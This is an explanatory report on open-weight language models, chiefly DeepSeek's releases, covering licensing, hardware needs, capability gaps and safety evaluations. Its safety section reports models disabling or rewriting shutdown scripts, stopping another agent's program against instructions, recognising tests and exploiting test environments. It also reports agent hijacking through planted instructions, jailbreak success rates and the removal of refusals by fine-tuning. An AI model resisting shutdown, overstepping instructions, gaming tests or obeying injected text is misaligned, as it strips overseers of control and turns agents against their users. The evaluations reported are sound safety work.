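# Open-Weight Release of Large Language Models: DeepSeek, Misuse, Governance and Use in Health and Education

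## What is an open-weight model, and what has DeepSeek released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. People mostly use the term for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text and computer code and can operate other software. After training such a model, a developer can publish the parameters or keep them and sell access, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their strongest models. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, China, became the best-known publisher of model parameters.

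### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a long, fixed sequence of calculations, and its parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers used in them. To run a model, a program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights don't change while the model runs, so two people with the same weights file have the same model.

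Training sets the weights. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, a program compares the model's prediction of each next token in a body of text with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. DeepSeek's technical report on its current generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports pre-training on 33 trillion tokens for the larger model, V4 Pro, and 32 trillion for the smaller, V4 Flash. Pre-training yields a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so a second stage follows. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and multi-step work with software tools. Each specialist trained on worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. DeepSeek then trained one model to reproduce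 the specialists' outputs. Developers usually also use this second stage to train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. DeepSeek's own work gives an idea of how much a model can change through further training. The July 2026 version of V4 Flash has the same design and size as the April preview, and according to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company redid only the second stage of training. A comparison on NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) page shows that the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 7.3 to 54.4. An outsider with a few thousand examples should not expect such a large gain, but fine-tuning adjusts the same weights in much the same way.

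### A hosted service or a download

In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) lists two ways to use the model. Users can download the weights, or they can use a hosted service, or API (application programming interface), where their software sends text to DeepSeek's computers and receives the answer under DeepSeek's terms of service.

The operator of a hosted service can still filter, log or refuse requests after launch, and can change the model behind a given name. Since 13 November 2026, DeepSeek has offered its customers an optional safety check that reviews both the request and the answer and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. The company asks anyone who serves the public to switch it on. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and began sending requests for that model to a newer one. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported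 that it planned to do the same with V4 Pro, but DeepSeek kept that model running because users asked for it.

None of this affected people who had downloaded the weights. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with the free program vLLM, still offers the April preview for anyone who wants to reproduce earlier results. People who run the downloaded model also do so without DeepSeek's safety check. NVIDIA, the chip maker, tells users on its V4 Pro model page that they are responsible for adding guardrails.

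Another company can also run the weights as its own service. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* page describes Google doing this. Google, rather than DeepSeek, is then the operator who can filter and log the customer's use. So a hospital or school that reports that it "uses DeepSeek" may be sending its data to DeepSeek, sending it to an American cloud company, or keeping it on site.

### Degrees of openness

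Developers and journalists often call all of these models "open source". Openness comes in degrees, though, and three are worth keeping apart:

- **Weights only.** Anyone can run the model and fine-tune it, but the developer does not show how it made it.
- **Weights and code.** The developer adds the programs that run the model and sometimes those that trained it.
- **Weights, code and data.** An outsider with enough computing power could repeat the training, at least roughly.

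The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for open-source AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable in practice, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough detail about the training data ("data information") for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

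The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that data information need not include all the data, because requiring every record would exclude fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing. A developer may withhold patient records if it describes them closely enough for another hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The developer must still share any data that it lawfully can.

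Few well-known models meet this standard. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. All five came from research groups or were built for research. Meta's Llama 2, Grok from X, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. Little had changed by September 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe the definition requires. Full release is still possible, however. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code.

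DeepSeek V4 also falls short on data. The company publishes the model's weights, code and a long technical report on its methods. In the model card, it mentions training on public internet text and datasets licensed from third parties, but gives little detail about their contents. A skilled person would need far more information to build an equivalent model.

Some people dispute that this disqualifies a model. They argue that nobody modifies a model by retraining it from scratch. People fine-tune the weights, which costs a tiny fraction as much, so the weights and the fine-tuning code should be enough. Other critics think the definition is too lax and want it to require all the training data, since no one can fully reproduce the model without it. The first objection seems right about changing a model but weaker about studying one. The Open Source Initiative argues in its comparison of open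 weights with open-source AI that an auditor who has only the weights cannot trace when or where a bias entered, which is a practical problem for a hospital considering a diagnostic tool. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term for DeepSeek's models than "open-source".

### What the MIT licence permits

DeepSeek releases V4 under the MIT licence, a short licence that programmers have used for decades. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the material for any purpose, including commercial ones. The only condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. The licence disclaims all warranties and liability, so DeepSeek makes no promise to users whose copies give harmful answers. It bans no uses and does not require users to report how they use the material, whereas some other developers use licence restrictions as a means of control.

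For example, the chip maker AMD converted part of V4 Pro's weights to a different number format and published the result as its own download. The download page, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4* (2026), includes DeepSeek's licence and AMD's own copyright notice for the changes. AMD needed no further permission to do this, and neither would a company that wanted to remove the model's refusals.

### DeepSeek's releases

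The dates below follow DeepSeek's change log. It lists several smaller updates in between.

| Date | Release | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | A reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 685 billion parameters, usable with or without the written reasoning |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview | Two models, Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and Flash (284 billion), each able to take in a million tokens at once |
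| 13 August 2026 | V4-Pro-0813 | The finished version of V4 Pro, with its release date in the name |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1 Flash | A new design with 552 billion parameters, plus large lookup tables, that also reads images; DeepSeek updated the weights on 17 October |

R1 made DeepSeek famous. Its capability and efficiency shocked investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Specialists who had followed DeepSeek were less surprised, because AI researchers already knew some of its methods.

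Many other developers also release open-weight models, and many of them are Chinese. Moonshot publishes the Kimi models, Alibaba the Qwen models and Z.AI the GLM models. Baidu had kept its models closed but by late 2025 was releasing the weights of some flagships. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, adds MiniMax and Ant Group in China, Arcee AI in the United States, Cohere in Canada and Sarvam in India, and NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron series. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought V4 Pro was probably the largest open-weight model when it appeared. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Tunguz (2026) puts at 2.8 trillion parameters, surpassed it within three months. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the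 eight. The figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they leave out self-hosted copies and people who use ChatGPT directly.

### What self-hosting takes

Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on computers that the user owns or rents. For a large model the first obstacle is memory, and a rough estimate takes one line:

memory for the weights (in bytes) = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

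Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes the file smaller but the weights less precise. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits each and 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits. The NVIDIA H200, a graphics processor commonly used to run large models, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding V4 Pro's parameters therefore requires 6 H200s at 4 bits or 12 at 8 bits, not counting working memory.

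The actual file is close to the lower estimate because DeepSeek stores the large majority of the weights at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8. The vLLM guide lists 865 gigabytes for the preview and about 893 for the finished version, which includes an extra component that speeds up text generation. Either version would fit on seven processors, but in practice operators use a server with eight, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total and leaves about 235 to spare with the finished version.

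The model needs that spare room to store intermediate results for every token in every open conversation, and long documents fill it quickly. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* deployment guide, an eight-processor H200 set-up can hold roughly 3.1 million tokens, or about three requests of the maximum length at the same time, and loading the weights takes 15 to 20 minutes on first start. The cloud company Spheron notes that an 8-bit version would not fit on one such server.

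V4 Pro uses a design called mixture of experts, in which only 49 billion of its parameters, about 3 per cent, are active for any one token. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page, the model has 384 small sub-networks, or experts, in a layer. A routing step picks six of them for each token, and one further expert always runs. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, and so the time and electricity used, but not the memory, because the next token may need six different experts and so all of them have to be kept in memory.

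The smaller models are much easier to house:

| | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash | V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion | 748 billion, including 196 billion in lookup tables | 284 billion |
| Weights at 4 bits | 800 GB | 374 GB | 142 GB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1,600 GB | 748 GB | 284 GB |
| Actual download | 893 GB | 511 GB | 160 GB |
| H200 processors to hold the download | 7 | 4 | 2 |

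The V4.1 Flash column draws on vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* guide. Two processors would hold V4 Flash's weights with room to spare, but vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* guide recommends four, half of a standard server. It also gives a set-up for a workstation with a single large processor, which a university department could plausibly run. V4 Pro needs a dedicated server and staff who can maintain it, which a large hospital group can manage but a village clinic cannot. Hardware is a common complaint even among professionals. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other.

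Fine-tuning every weight in a model takes far more memory than running it, because training must store several additional numbers per weight. Other methods use less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, so many more people can fine-tune a model.

### Release is permanent

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, as Baidu did with some of its flagships, but it cannot take them back afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, describes open-weight releases as "one-directional" for this reason. If DeepSeek deleted V4 Pro from Hugging Face, the website where it publishes its weights, AMD's modified version, Google's hosted copy and every private download would still work. The MIT licence also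 has no clause for withdrawing the permission it gives.

Almost everything therefore depends on the decision made before release. DeepSeek acknowledged this in early December 2026, when it published conditions for withholding its most capable weights (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). But the document was gone from the company's website a day later (观察者网, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

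Faults are hard to fix for the same reason. The operator of a hosted service can correct a fault once for all its users, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version, and Tse and colleagues note that nothing guarantees people will install it. If someone finds a flaw in V4 Pro next year, it will remain in every copy whose owner has not replaced it.

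## How capable are open-weight models, and how do DeepSeek's fare in safety tests?

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models range from about two months to ten, with most between three and eight. The estimates differ mainly because evaluators choose different tests and models. When DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out, it was the strongest Chinese model the US government had tested, but models from other Chinese developers have since overtaken it. DeepSeek's models improved in safety tests during 2026, though their safeguards still often fail when someone deliberately tries to bypass them.

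### How CAISI measures the gap

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models. In April 2026, it ran the preview version of V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule (CAISI, 2026). The benchmarks cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

A plain average of the nine scores would be hard to interpret, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and not every model has taken every one. CAISI instead borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has a capability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

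p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

If capability equals difficulty, p is 50 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent for tasks well below the model's level and zero for tasks well above it. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. CAISI gives the five subject areas equal weight, so three mathematics benchmarks together don't count for more than a single reasoning benchmark.

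CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error just under 30 points. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would have, by this formula, about a 75 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. CAISI puts V4 Pro eight months behind because the earlier American model closest to its level, GPT-5, was then about eight months old.

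The formula assumes that capability is a single quantity, so that a model ahead on one kind of task is ahead on all of them. V4 Pro doesn't fit this well. CAISI's scores for individual benchmarks show almost no lag in mathematics and a very large one elsewhere:

| Benchmark | Tasks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
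| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (held out) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
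| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

"Held out" means the tasks are not public, so a developer can't have trained on them, even by accident, though a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. V4 Pro is within six points of GPT-5.5 on the science and mathematics benchmarks but 33 to 39 points behind on the top three rows.

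DeepSeek's own results are more favorable. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, whereas a developer can report the ones that suit its model. A faulty set-up is unlikely to be the cause, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

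V4 Pro may have done so much worse on tests that DeepSeek did not report because public test questions, or similar ones, ended up in its training data. But the cybersecurity benchmark also draws on challenges from a public platform, and V4 Pro did badly on it too (CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks). So the kind of work probably matters as well. PortBench and the cybersecurity challenges require a long series of actions with software tools, while a mathematics problem needs one good chain of reasoning.

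V4 Pro is cheap for what it can do. CAISI compared its cost on seven benchmarks with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in capability and price. V4 Pro cost less on five of them, and across the seven it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

### Other measurements

CAISI has since tested a stronger open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with GPT-5.2 in overall capability and with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Those models were six and four months old, respectively, when GLM-5.2 came out in June. Z.AI itself placed GLM-5.2 between two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, in coding. On PortBench, though, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro and far below Opus 4.6's 60 per cent.

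*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cybersecurity. In 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, while V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before V4 Pro. Overall, AISI puts the lag between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

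AISI treats the network simulation as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations and a model can stall in one for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity, such as losing track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so its figures may slightly overstate the gap.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models between January and May 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months and an October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity, which put the leading open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

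Epoch's data also suggest how uncertain all such estimates of the lag are. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. Taken at face value, the interval allows anything from no lag to one of more than eight months. The errors in different models' scores are probably correlated, which would make the real uncertainty smaller, but a difference of one month between two estimates still means very little.

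The most recent figure is also one of the lowest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching its score and the open model's weights becoming public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

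| Source | Open model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro preview | Five subject areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Many benchmarks in one index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
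| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 64 days at release of the weights, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the figures differ

The lags reported by CAISI (eight months) and Raschka (93 days) are for different models. CAISI measured DeepSeek's preview from April, and Raschka measured the best open model from any developer more than seven months later. The lag also depends on which developers are included. On the same day and index as Raschka's figure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

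DeepSeek's current flagship is the August version of V4 Pro, so CAISI's figure may not describe it. *New AI Model* (it-daily, 2026) describes that version's first benchmark results as mixed but its detection of security vulnerabilities as impressive.

The choice of tests matters at least as much, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. When it appeared in July 2026, it beat the leading models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On Raschka's index it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. In a joint cybersecurity test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, it never achieved the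 most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

Open models consistently lag further behind closed ones when the test questions are private. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model an open model crosses each one. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Hosting problems may distort the private results. People who run private benchmarks often use open models through outside hosting companies, to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on servers it controlled,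 and V4 Pro still fell well behind on the held-out tests.

The choice of measurement date can also add a month or more to the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. No better open model appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. The lag at release measures how quickly open developers catch up, while the current lag matters more to someone choosing a model.

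All these methods measure how long ago closed models reached a level that open models have now reached, so they leave out anything that no open model can do yet. This omission could matter a good deal in cybersecurity, where AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict when open models will match them. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached a given level earlier with models they kept private.

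It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that it narrowed in cybersecurity. The LessWrong analysis, written before Kimi K3 came out, found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different benchmarks for each, arguing that a benchmark suits the models of its own period and loses its value once most models do well on it. By its account, a closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of an era and others then work out how it did so. Open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before, though three eras are not many from which to draw a trend.

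How far open models trail in ability depends on how fast the best models improve, as well as on the lag in months. Lyptus Research measures cybersecurity skill by how long a task would take a human expert. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's estimate that open models trail by about 5.7 months, and that the length of task the best models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures hold, the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one.

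The private tests are probably the best guide for a hospital or company choosing a model, since its own work will also be new to the model. That favours a gap of six months or more over Raschka's three. The LessWrong post speculates that the gap on real work is even larger, because closed laboratories have more customers and learn from how they use the models.

### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro

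The most detailed public safety test of a DeepSeek model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), from late November. DeepSeek commissioned it from Concordia, which is based in Beijing. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings.

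These terms are good, and the report includes unflattering results, but DeepSeek paid for it. Concordia also co-wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, whose GLM 5.3 is one of the models compared. The others are the April version of V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

The assessment covers five areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report. Sixteen test what the model can do, 13 how it tends to behave, and 7 how well it withstands attempts to bypass its safeguards. Concordia tested the model with and without external guardrails, which are filters and monitors that an operator can add.

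V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It can help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and it may make certain laboratory tasks easier for people who lack the knowledge. It knows a lot of chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the best models compared. When it tried to manipulate people covertly, its attempts were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It declined requests to persuade people on harmful topics much more often than the April version did, but still clearly less often than the other models.

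The shutdown results attracted the most attention. V4 Pro rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Otherwise, Concordia found that the model had little ability to escape control. It was poor at copying or improving itself and at acting covertly over long periods.

Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. Concordia scores safety out of 100, and when its testers adapted their requests to get past the model's refusals, the score fell by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails raised resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI, an American research group, also called the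 built-in safeguards brittle after an earlier test. AISI found that V4 Pro's occasional refusals hardly hindered its cybersecurity tests.

The worse set of numbers applies to self-hosting, which comes without guardrails. Even those numbers may make the models look safer than they are, because Concordia tested them through DeepSeek's hosted service, using only prompts and leaving the weights unaltered.

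The shutdown figures should be read with more caution. Concordia checked its records for signs that the model had detected it was in a test, and found them frequently in the evaluations of shutdown and of misbehaviour by agents. If V4 Pro behaves better when it detects a test, 40 per cent is too low. But the figure is too high if the model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a puzzle in which switching off the script is the expected solution, which is equally possible. The published summary doesn't give enough information to tell which is closer to the truth. Concordia also found that the model tended to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though this seldom produced an actual shortcut.

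### The October 2026 tests

A month earlier, Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had published similar results for a different model. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), as carried by AsiaOne, Fangcun ran 34 evaluations on the October update of V4.1 Flash to test whether it would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no funding, free computing or special access, but Fangcun works with DeepSeek's competitors. According to Stan, it helped Tencent test its Hy4 model before release.

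The October update did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The figure dropped to 2 per cent when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In one long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program.

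Fangcun's 39 per cent is close to Concordia's 40, but the models and probably the scenarios differ, so the match may be a coincidence. The drop to 2 per cent is more informative, because a model whose main goal was to keep running would presumably resist shutdown whatever its instructions. Fangcun's researchers attribute the resistance to the model's "drive to finish the job", which would make a shutdown another obstacle to completing its task. A deployer can therefore remove much of the problem with a sentence of instructions. This would not have helped in the memory case, where the model ignored an instruction it already had. Like Concordia, Fangcun warns that the model often appeared to recognise the tests.

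### CAISI's 2025 evaluation

The best-known criticism of DeepSeek's safety concerns models that the company has since replaced. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1) and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models are OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Because gpt-oss is also open-weight, the evaluation compares DeepSeek's models with American ones more than it compares open models with closed ones.

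CAISI tested the models for agent hijacking, which it defines as planting malicious instructions in the emails, websites or files an AI agent reads while it works, to turn the agent against its user. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common method for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them and the American models with 8 per cent.

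The announcement was openly political, with the Secretary of Commerce calling the Chinese models "adversary AI" and crediting President Trump's policy for the evaluation. Its politics are a reason to read the measurements carefully, but hardly a reason to dismiss them. A year later, Concordia, a Chinese organisation working for DeepSeek, found that a newer model also lost most of its safety under determined attack, although Concordia's scores are not on the same scale as CAISI's.

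More recent results suggest that the weakness is not inherent to open weights. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also withstood automated attacks for longer than the other open models tested, though not for as long as the closed American ones. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their operators' filters on and the Chinese ones without any, as a self-hosting user would run them. This fairly compares what users get, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training.

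### Political slant

CAISI's 2025 evaluation also covered politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese answers.

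In November 2025 CAISI repeated the exercise for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. The figure was 7 per cent in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

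An American government office decided which statements counted as misleading, so a reader may reasonably discount the comparison with American models. The difference between languages is harder to dismiss, because the office applied the same standard to the same model. The questions were chosen for their sensitivity, so the percentages don't show how often an ordinary user would get a slanted answer. The percentages are also out of date for DeepSeek, since CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro includes no results on political questions.

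## What is gained by releasing weights openly?

People who hold a model's weights can examine it, change it and keep running the same version without the developer's permission. Nearly every argument for open release rests on one of these abilities. The evidence is strongest for research. Prices have also fallen a lot, partly because of open release. The case is more mixed for national independence, because most of the popular open-weight models now come from one country, and weakest for cyber defence.

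### Who makes the case

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. The letter began with 25 signatories and, by Microsoft's count, ended with more than 270. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent a US ban or limits on open-weight models.

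James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, points out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Several sell products needed for self-hosting, such as NVIDIA's chips and Dell's servers. OpenAI, which sells closed models, signed later.

Much of the data on prices and adoption comes from Mozilla and other supporters of open release. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report on them as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Stanford HAI explains that Chinese developers hope free models will earn them credibility and bring customers to their paid services. The Chinese government promotes open release as part of its industrial and foreign policy. Academic authors have less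 money at stake, but they need access to models for their own work.

### Checking a model's behaviour

Someone with a model's weights can run it on its own, without the hidden instructions and filters that a hosted service may add. When a hosted service refuses a question, an outsider can't tell which part of the system was responsible. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the credit assignment problem and see no reliable way round it for closed models.

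Open weights allowed researchers to test whether DeepSeek's R1 was itself censored. Users had found that it would not discuss some Chinese political topics, but a filter on DeepSeek's website could have explained this. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed that the downloadable model was censored too. They compiled 96 categories of sensitive topics, largely from articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and another language model. They discarded any question that one of three American models treated as unsafe, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count as censorship.

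R1 censored its answers to about 10,030 of the remaining questions. For 97 per cent of these, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It openly refused to answer the rest. The researchers kept only questions that R1 censored, so the total does not measure how often it censors.

Other groups have since fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the resulting versions refuse fewer political questions and still reason well. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards in the same way.

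Unlike open-source code, which a programmer can read to see why a program behaves as it does, a weights file is a long list of numbers without explanations. Naseh and colleagues could locate the censorship in the model but had to infer that DeepSeek's training put it there. Settling that question would require DeepSeek's unpublished training data and records.

Some scrutiny of a model doesn't require its weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 frequently censored topics. On nearly all the topics, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive keywords than the answer did. An auditor can make this comparison using only a service that displays the reasoning.

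### Research inside the model

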